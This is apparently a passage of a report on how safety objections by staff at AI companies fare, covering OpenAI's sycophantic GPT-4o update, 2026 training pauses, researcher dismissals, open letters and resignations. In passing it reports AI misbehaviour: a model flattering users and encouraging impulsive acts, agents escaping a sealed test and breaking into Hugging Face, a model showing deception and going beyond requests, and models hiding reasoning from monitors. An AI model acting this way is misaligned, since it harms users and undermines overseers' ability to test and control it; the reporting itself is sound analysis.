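OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it overruled some of its own testers. In April 2025, the company's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional reliance.

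Before the launch, the update did well in most of OpenAI's behaviour tests. A small number of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model, a practice it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

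OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned deliberate misuse of the model. So when a few people's impressions conflicted with encouraging numbers, the company relied on the numbers.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

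The positive results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also relied partly on those ratings. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training would produce more flattery and the tests would show satisfied users. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on users' ratings, so it deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad signals would give it.

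By OpenAI's account, the testers' impressions reached the people making the decision, who considered holding the update back. That is much better than Tom leaving Ruth's note out of his report. It is unclear whether anyone gave the testers reasons for the decision before the launch, or whether any of them had asked for a delay. The account is also the company's own, written after the outcome was known, and "felt slightly off" may seem more like a warning now than it did then. Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine.

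OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The first promise matters most for objectors because a tester with a vague but serious worry could now cite it to argue against a launch, although it sets no threshold for how strong the worry has to be.

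### Did staff objections stop anything in 2026?

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and then held back a finished model. The published explanations mostly give causes other than staff objections, although from the outside these look like cases where worried staff won.

OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and early test results on Astra as reasons for the first pause. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. But in a September article, Fortune (2026) attributed the training pause to the break-in and the extra security restrictions to the evidence about Astra.

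The dates support the September version. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the training pause began in late July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until August 6 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The formal threshold therefore probably didn't start the pause, though it can explain the restrictions on Astra, which the framework required according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026).

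The cause of the second pause is clearer. On September 20, an agent in a supposedly sealed test got around the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Kahn reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix.

The case that staff concerns led to the third decision is stronger. On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns, which *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes as "voiced by its researchers". A Chinese account of the New York Times reporting, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), gives the same reason. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, says the company scrapped a release planned for October.

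Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model also did badly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers were therefore probably reporting poor results, which is much easier than arguing against good ones, as the GPT-4o testers had to. No published account describes an executive who wanted to release the model and changed their mind.

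| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | Most likely trigger | Published evidence of a staff objection |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause from late July | Hugging Face incident | None |
| Restrictions on Astra, August 7 | Tests, expert assessments and the Critical threshold | None beyond the expert assessments |
| Second training pause, September | Agent escaping a sealed test | None |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Poor results on deception and overstepping | Researchers voiced concerns |

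Staff may have had more influence than the table suggests. People inside the company wrote the framework, designed the tests and interpreted the results, and a threshold they agreed on in calmer times can have the same effect as an objection without anyone having to raise one. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also notes that warnings from former researchers and several resignations came before Sam Altman told staff in September that he might seek a joint pause with rivals. The warnings and resignations may have influenced him, but so may the security incidents, which also came before his statement.

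Yicai (2026), a Chinese business outlet, quotes online commenters with more cynical explanations. They wondered whether the August pause was marketing, or whether AI companies would start citing safety when a training run went badly. Outsiders can't easily rule these explanations out, but they fit GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because admitting that a new model is unusually deceptive is bad publicity.

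Successful objections are easy to miss, because a fault fixed before release seldom makes the news. In one hospital study that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed, 74–78% of trainee and senior doctors could recall a trainee speaking up to prevent harm to a patient. Engineers at AI companies may win small arguments just as routinely, and the public record would contain hardly any of them.

### The split between researchers and executives

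*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

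Some of the employees' worries were technical. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. This makes it harder for decision-makers to judge whether a model is safe, since one that behaves well only during tests will still pass them. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue also feared that executives would put profit first, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

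Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have given reasons for continuing, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, which retells the Axios story with more background. They point to medical breakthroughs, faster science, less inequality and better living standards, and warn that China could overtake American companies if the United States holds back. Amodei has said that speed and safety don't necessarily conflict, and has promised not to accelerate without enough confidence that people can keep control.

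In the false-alarm example, these arguments imply that a pause does more harm. If an executive counts delayed medicines and a lost lead over China, and puts the harm of each pause at 5 units instead of 1, pausing on every objection is worthwhile only if averting a failure is worth more than 28.75 units. A researcher who thinks a failure could mean losing control of AI altogether might value averting it at thousands of units, far above that threshold. Neither has to be greedy or hysterical to reach their conclusion. But executives stand to gain financially from releasing models, so staff have some reason to ask for evidence that a delay would do as much harm as the executives say.

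The companies dispute the idea that they don't listen. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Both companies described actions and not just polite acknowledgement, but neither showed whether an employee's objection led to those actions.

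The interviews can't show how common these views are, because people who talk to reporters about internal debates are probably more worried than their colleagues. The division isn't simply between ranks, since Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's head of alignment said publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

One compromise under discussion would keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would satisfy someone who objects only to a public release, but not someone who thinks the model is unsafe for the company's own staff to use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though the company had never released them. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

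## Suppression, retaliation and fair dismissal

Suppose the director overrules Ruth, and three weeks later the company dismisses her for sending the test logs to a friend at a university. Ruth says the company is punishing her for objecting. The director says anyone who sent out those logs would have lost their job. Both may believe what they say.

Suppression means using power over people or information to keep a concern from being voiced, or from reaching anyone who could act on it. Retaliation means harming an employee for raising a concern. Retaliation often suppresses concerns by removing the objector and frightening others, but a company can suppress a concern without harming anyone, for instance by paying a departing engineer to keep quiet.

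Overruling an objection is neither suppression nor retaliation. If the director explains why the launch will go ahead and leaves Ruth in her job with the same access as before, she has lost the argument but can still raise objections later.

Enforcing confidentiality is harder to tell apart from suppression, because it also stops people from saying things. One check is how the company would treat someone who shared the same information for a different reason. The company is protecting the logs if it would also dismiss a salesperson who sent them to impress a customer. If it would only give the salesperson a reminder, it probably dismissed Ruth for her criticism. A rule applied evenly can still suppress concerns if it covers too much, for example by keeping every test result from the company's own board.

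### Ways to suppress a concern

Each of the usual means also has an ordinary use, so the act alone proves little.

| Means | Ordinary reason for it | What would suggest suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Gag contract | Protecting trade secrets | It forbids criticism based on public facts |
| Exclusion from decisions | Keeping meetings small | Only the objector loses the invitation |
| Reassignment | Another team needs the person's skills | The check that the person was running stops |
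| Disbanding a team | Placing safety staff with the people who build models | The team's findings no longer reach executives |
| Dismissal | Poor work or a broken rule | Others who did the same keep their jobs |
| Hunting for leakers | Preventing theft of designs | Investigators look only at critics |

Reorganisations are especially hard to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness, although OpenAI disputes that this team is gone. The Next Web adds a fourth, the mission alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months. CTech reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the latest change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Safety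 staff who sit with the people building a model may hear about faults sooner, but they may also end up reporting to a manager who wants to launch it.

A company can also weaken a team without closing it. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of superalignment in 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling" for computing resources, according to The Irish Times (2024). Limits on publishing can weaken a team too. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage said on leaving OpenAI that it had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish on the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to that article. Companies have good reasons to review papers for secrets, so it would help to know whether OpenAI held back reassuring papers as often as worrying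 ones.

AIWI lists a report that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had seen leaked information. AIWI relies on public reports and did not ask the companies to comment.

### A test for retaliation

A dismissal, demotion or other penalty is retaliation if four statements are true:

1. The employee raised a concern.
2. Whoever decided on the penalty knew about the concern.
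3. The employee then suffered harm.
4. The harm would not have followed if the employee had kept quiet.

Documents and witnesses can often establish the first three. The last is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened if Ruth had not objected. A manager who wants to get rid of her is unlikely to write down why, and may not even know. Someone who has found Ruth irritating ever since she delayed a meeting may sincerely judge her log-sharing more harshly than the same act by a friend.

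A dismissal can be retaliatory even when the employee is proven to have broken a rule. Suppose a company has 200 engineers, 20 of them known critics, and 10% of both critics and non-critics have broken a rule about sharing files. Investigators search only the critics' computers and find two offenders, and the company dismisses both. The other 18 offenders keep their jobs, and the two critics would have kept theirs if they had never criticised anything.

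Treating every objector as immune from dismissal is the opposite mistake, because an employee who expects to be dismissed for misconduct could file an objection first to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

A dismissal soon after a safety objection may be a coincidence, though people often cite the timing as evidence of retaliation. If a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year, the chance that it dismisses a given person in a particular three-week period is only about 0.3%. But if 1,000 employees raise concerns over the years, about three of them will lose their jobs within three weeks by chance alone, and newspapers will probably write about those three. Timing is better evidence when someone can show whether the disciplinary case began before or after the objection.

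Written reasons help because they commit the company to one explanation. If Ruth's dismissal letter cites the logs and a spokesperson later cites poor performance, the change suggests that neither was the real reason. The best evidence is usually how the company treated other people. Ideally, one would compare Ruth with people who shared files but never objected, and with people who objected as loudly but shared nothing, although outsiders can rarely see either group.

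### Gebru, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's exit terms

In late 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. She and several colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said she would do so if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an angry e-mail to an internal group about how Google treated women and minority staff. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that her e-mail was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

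Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had been submitted for review only a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google held an inquiry and promised new procedures for sensitive departures, but did not publish the inquiry's findings.

AIWI files the case under suppression of knowledge about AI risks, but Google made two decisions that should be judged separately. Blocking the paper was suppression if the complaints about its quality were an excuse. Ending her employment was retaliation if Google would have negotiated with someone who made the same demands about a paper praising language models. The e-mail makes the retaliation question harder to answer, because it was both the conduct Google objected to and itself a complaint.

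OpenAI's exit terms are easier to judge because they were in writing. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

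Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, released them from the non-disparagement promise unless it bound both sides, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had the ordinary duty to protect confidential information. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns.

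Altman's point that nobody lost any shares is a weak defence, since the threat of losing them could keep people quiet without being carried out. The terms also covered criticism based on public information, so a former employee who criticised OpenAI using only its own press releases would have broken them.

The same spring, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, reported that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK noted that an internal investigation preceded the dismissals and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

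Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast that June, he said he had sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he would have kept his job without the memo, so his dismissal was retaliation even if the document did contain secrets. If OpenAI's account is accurate, he would have been dismissed anyway. A third possibility is that he was dismissed because of the power struggle, which would make the dismissal unfair but not retaliation for a safety concern.

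### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni resembles Aschenbrenner's. It began with a September article about a design for OpenAI's Astra models that reportedly made them perform better but left less of their reasoning visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. Security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and used disappearing messages. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on October 1.

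OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

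The researchers, in their letter and in posts quoted by NPR and ABC News, describe three rather different cases:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and believed senior staff supported the work |
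| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

All three deny having leaked the design. Korbak and colleagues argue that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. That makes them less likely sources, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to harm their cause. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

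Korbak's alleged breach involved contact with outside evaluators, which was also part of his work. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invited outside experts to test its models. After the Hugging Face incident, it let METR and Redwood Research examine its records for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Talking to METR therefore can't have been the offence in itself. If there was one, it lay in what he passed on or how, and OpenAI has not said publicly what that was. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An evaluator might need such information to understand an incident, but a thief might also need it to cause one.

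The four-part test gives a mixed result in this case. The three had raised concerns in a general sense, by campaigning inside the company to keep models' reasoning visible and allow outside scrutiny. But their letter does not identify a specific objection that OpenAI punished. They were clearly harmed, and senior people very probably knew their views, since Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and top executives.

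It is much less certain whether OpenAI would have dismissed them anyway. The timing slightly favours the company, because the three had held their views for some time and the investigation reportedly started only after the article. But an investigation that starts for a legitimate reason can still single out critics. Nothing published shows how many people with access to the design had to unlock their phones, or whether OpenAI kept anyone who had talked just as freely with outsiders about less awkward subjects. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter on pacing AI development, and there are no reports that the company dismissed the others, which suggests that signing it was not enough to get someone dismissed.

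If Korbak is right about the missing written reasons, they count against OpenAI. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but such messages leave the company unable to check what its staff sent and the staff unable to prove their innocence. The answer may also differ from person to person, since a dispute over an executive's inbox has little to do with how someone spoke to METR.

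Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask for some of the missing facts, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any by early December. The researchers had also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI still listed METR among the evaluators working on site.

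### How common retaliation is

Nobody has published a rate of retaliation for AI companies. Surveys in other sectors give very different figures:

- In an Australian study of 118 public agencies, published in 2008, about 22% of people who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly for it.
- The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, found in 2010 that about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals.
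- The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found that the share of US workers who said they had suffered for reporting misconduct rose from 22% in 2013 to 79% in 2020.
- Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, who studied American whistleblowers in the 1990s, found that 69% had lost their jobs or had to retire.

The NHS figure of 4% is lower than all of these, but it counts cases that staff brought to a guardian whose job is to look after them. Rothschild and Miethe looked for people already known as whistleblowers, whose disputes had usually gone badly. Surveys of current employees have the opposite problem, because they miss anyone the employer has already dismissed. The jump from 22% to 79% in seven years probably reflects changes in how people answered as well as in how employers behaved.

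In all of these surveys, people reported whether they had suffered for speaking up, so the results show what employees believe about the last part of the test, and some of them will be wrong. Most of the surveys also concern misconduct, while Ruth alleges only that a test was too weak. Still, they suggest that she was not being paranoid when she put the risk of harm at 10% in her original calculation.

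### Why a justified dismissal can silence other people

A chilling effect occurs when staff stay silent because of what they saw happen to a colleague who spoke up. It depends on what staff believe, so even a fair dismissal can cause it.

Suppose Ruth still has her job and puts her risk of harm at 5%, which gives speaking up a total of +1. The company then dismisses a colleague who had criticised a release, and says only that he broke a rule. Ruth decides that her own risk is 20% if this was retaliation and still 5% if it wasn't. Speaking up stops being worthwhile for her once her risk passes 6.25%, which happens when she thinks the chance of retaliation is more than about 8%. She would therefore keep quiet even if the company were telling the truth and she were 90% sure of it.

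The dismissal may also make her avoid things the company allows. If she doesn't know which messages led to her colleague's dismissal, she may stop asking outside evaluators how they set their time limits. Korbak and colleagues make this argument when they write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

There is less research on witnesses of retaliation than on its victims. In "Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak" (2007), James Detert and Amy Edmondson described stories at a large company about people who had criticised a senior manager in public and were "suddenly gone". These stories discouraged employees who had never been punished themselves from speaking up. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) offer stronger evidence that the harm employees expect affects whether they complain. They found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing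 a job less painful, employees filed more complaints with the regulator about unsafe workplaces.

Explanations can soften the effect. Joel Brockner and colleagues found in 1990 that employees who kept their jobs after a round of layoffs reacted better when managers had explained the layoffs well, particularly when the situation was unusual or uncertain. An explanation may help less after a dismissal for misconduct, which, unlike a layoff, involves an accusation. An employer also has reasons to say little, such as the dismissed person's privacy and the risk of revealing the secret it is trying to protect.

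It is too early to tell how strong the effect at OpenAI has been. OpenAI told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but frightened employees have little reason to believe a general assurance. In November, many insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic still described their worries to Axios, so they hadn't fallen silent altogether. But people who will talk to a reporter anonymously may no longer dare to talk to their manager.

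### What a company loses when it can't trust its staff

ABC News reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals partly by saying that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". This is a serious argument about safety as well as secrecy. Ruth found the truncated attempts because her company let her read the raw logs. Suppose 40 people can read them and each has a 5% chance of noticing the fault. The chance that somebody notices is about 87%. If the company responds to a leak by limiting access to five people, the chance falls to about 23%, so leaks can reduce the number of objections even when nobody is afraid to object.

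The threat of theft is also real. Free Press Journal mentions that an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals, and some OpenAI employees had warned for years that spies could steal the company's technology. A company that took those warnings seriously would have to enforce its rules on information, sometimes against people who care about safety, since an evaluator with strong views about AI risk can lose a document as easily as anyone else.

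But a harsh response can also reduce openness. Engineers who fear their employer's investigators may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the people who still have access to the logs less useful. How much this matters depends on whether staff can tell what the rules are. A company could list which employees may discuss which subjects with which evaluators, and have someone answer questions about borderline cases within a day and record the answers. Resolving Korbak's dispute with OpenAI would then mostly require comparing his messages with that record.

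Disputed dismissals could go to an outside reviewer, who would read the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The reviewer would also need to see how the company had treated other people who broke the same rule. If the company chose and paid the reviewer, Ruth might not believe the result, but it would give her more evidence than a spokesperson's statement.

The two sides in the October dispute are closest on the need to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The researchers asked OpenAI for this clarification, and NPR reports that in a memo the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

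## Resignations, open letters and whistleblowing

Suppose the director overrules Ruth but doesn't fire her, and the company releases the agent on schedule. Ruth has told only people at the company about the weak test. She can now resign, tell someone outside the company, or do both.

Whistleblowing usually means disclosing an employer's wrongdoing or dangerous conduct to someone who could act on it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which argues for new legislation, distinguishes disclosures inside the company, to a government body and to the public. People can also raise concerns outside the company without disclosing much, for example by signing an open letter.

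### Five ways to go outside

| Route | What outsiders learn | What Ruth risks | Influence she keeps inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet exit | Only that she left | Unvested shares and her access to the model | None |
| Public resignation | Her opinion, and her evidence if she breaks confidentiality | The same, plus her reputation and perhaps a lawsuit | Only through colleagues who agree with her |
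| Collective letter | Whatever all the signers can agree on | Little if many sign, more if the letter criticises her employer | Nearly all |
| Report to a regulator | The evidence, in confidence | Dismissal if the company finds out, though the law may protect her | Most, while her name stays secret |
| Leak to the press | Whatever a reporter can confirm | Dismissal and a lawsuit, usually with no legal protection | Most, until someone identifies her |

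The ways Ruth could tell outsiders the most about her agent are also the riskiest for her. Signing an open letter is much safer, but a thousand signers can't vouch for a time limit that only forty people have seen in the logs. The order also matters, because Ruth can sign a letter this month and still resign next month, but she can't read the logs after she resigns.

A journalist writing in Transformer says almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had already tried an official channel and failed. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent, serious concerns, but would prefer a more structured channel if one existed.

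### Do departures drain a company of objectors?

Whether internal objections weaken when staff can easily leave, as Hirschman thought, depends partly on who replaces those who go. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 testers are willing to object to a release, and each year 30% of these objectors leave, compared with 10% of the other testers. If a fifth of the replacements are objectors, the number of objectors eventually settles at about 8. If half are, it settles at 25, so a company that attracts worried people from its rivals can gain objectors even while it loses them quickly.

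Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to Global News, a group of former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to take a more cautious approach. Jan Leike went there after resigning from OpenAI. The signatories of a July 2026 open letter include a William Saunders and a Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic, apparently the same men who had signed a critical letter as former OpenAI staff two years earlier. Departures may therefore have moved objectors from OpenAI to a rival, where they can help only with that rival's releases. Ruth's old employer will likewise have one fewer person reading its logs.

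A good outside offer can also make people who stay more willing to speak up. Caryl Rusbult and colleagues found in 1988 that employees with better job alternatives were more likely both to leave and to speak up. No comparable study of AI companies appears to exist.

People who leave can often speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date. If Ruth left, she could describe this month's test accurately for years, but within a few months she would have no first-hand knowledge of the model her former colleagues were testing. Departures therefore seem more likely to draw attention to general warnings about a company than to objections to its next release.

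### The "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The signers asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism. Finally, they would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other procedures had failed. The fourth was the most contentious because it would let an employee decide when the procedures had failed. The signers accepted that staff should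 protect trade secrets and should use an adequate anonymous procedure once one existed.

Seven signers gave their names, and all but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already left the company they were criticising. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The group is small, but this fits the idea that people speak more freely once they have left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its Integrity Line.

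OpenAI announced in May that it would drop its non-disparagement terms, after the press reported on them and before the letter was published. This timing doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' claim that the letter made OpenAI drop the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign them probably contributed more than the letter he later joined.

### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

A much larger group published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. The signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

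Sources give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing:

- On July 28, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures.
- On July 29, the letter's own site showed 1,171, and the commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224.
- By August 2, Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

Signing the letter carried unusually little risk. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the first to sign, and both companies endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous. Some may have feared their employer and others strangers on the internet, but the list doesn't include their reasons.

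By contrast, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in February 2026 supporting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their employers were negotiating with the Pentagon at the time and could have lost a contract over the letter. That makes it a better test of whether staff feel free to disagree than a letter the chief executive has signed.

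thezvi quoted an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed the letter by the evening of July 28. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share could mean that worried people have gathered there, or that signing felt safer where several founders had signed. The roughly 90% of Anthropic staff who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may never have seen it.

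Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. The commentator thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought it worthwhile, because plainer language would have attracted fewer signers. Because of this trade-off, a mass letter can show that many insiders are worried but is of limited use for a readiness objection, since it can't specify which test to repeat.

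### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon's name was on the July list. On September 8, he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Before leaving the industry, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to a reporter who interviewed him and spoke on a programme carried by TPT.

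Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a warning about the direction of the industry rather than an objection to a particular model. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also said he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held shares in OpenAI.

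Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was speaking personally. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

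This is evidence of freedom to speak. Many companies would not let a senior employee announce that the company lacks a plan for its most serious problem, especially while preparing to sell shares to the public. There are no reports that Anthropic punished either man.

The episode is weaker evidence about objections that a model is not ready for release. Both researchers hold senior positions, and both were repeating a worry that Anthropic's leaders had voiced themselves. Within days, Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Neither researcher revealed a confidential test result or asked the company to withhold a model. A junior tester who wrote that next week's release rested on an invalid test would be contradicting the company about something specific and expensive. Hubinger's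 post doesn't show how Anthropic would treat that person.

If Marks is right about senior staff, fear of speaking up may not be the main obstacle to stopping a dangerous project. The people with the most power would already share the concern but continue for other reasons, such as Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. Coxon made the related claim that executives express fear in private but soften their language in the press (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

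Coxon's resignation reached far more people than earlier ones. By September 13, according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. paddo attributes the wider reach to the colleagues who confirmed the post. Interconnects gives more weight to existing public alarm. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an interview in advance, so the attention wasn't entirely spontaneous.

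It is hard to say what the attention changed. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared four days later, but it also followed the Hugging Face incident and the July letter. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

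### What the law protects

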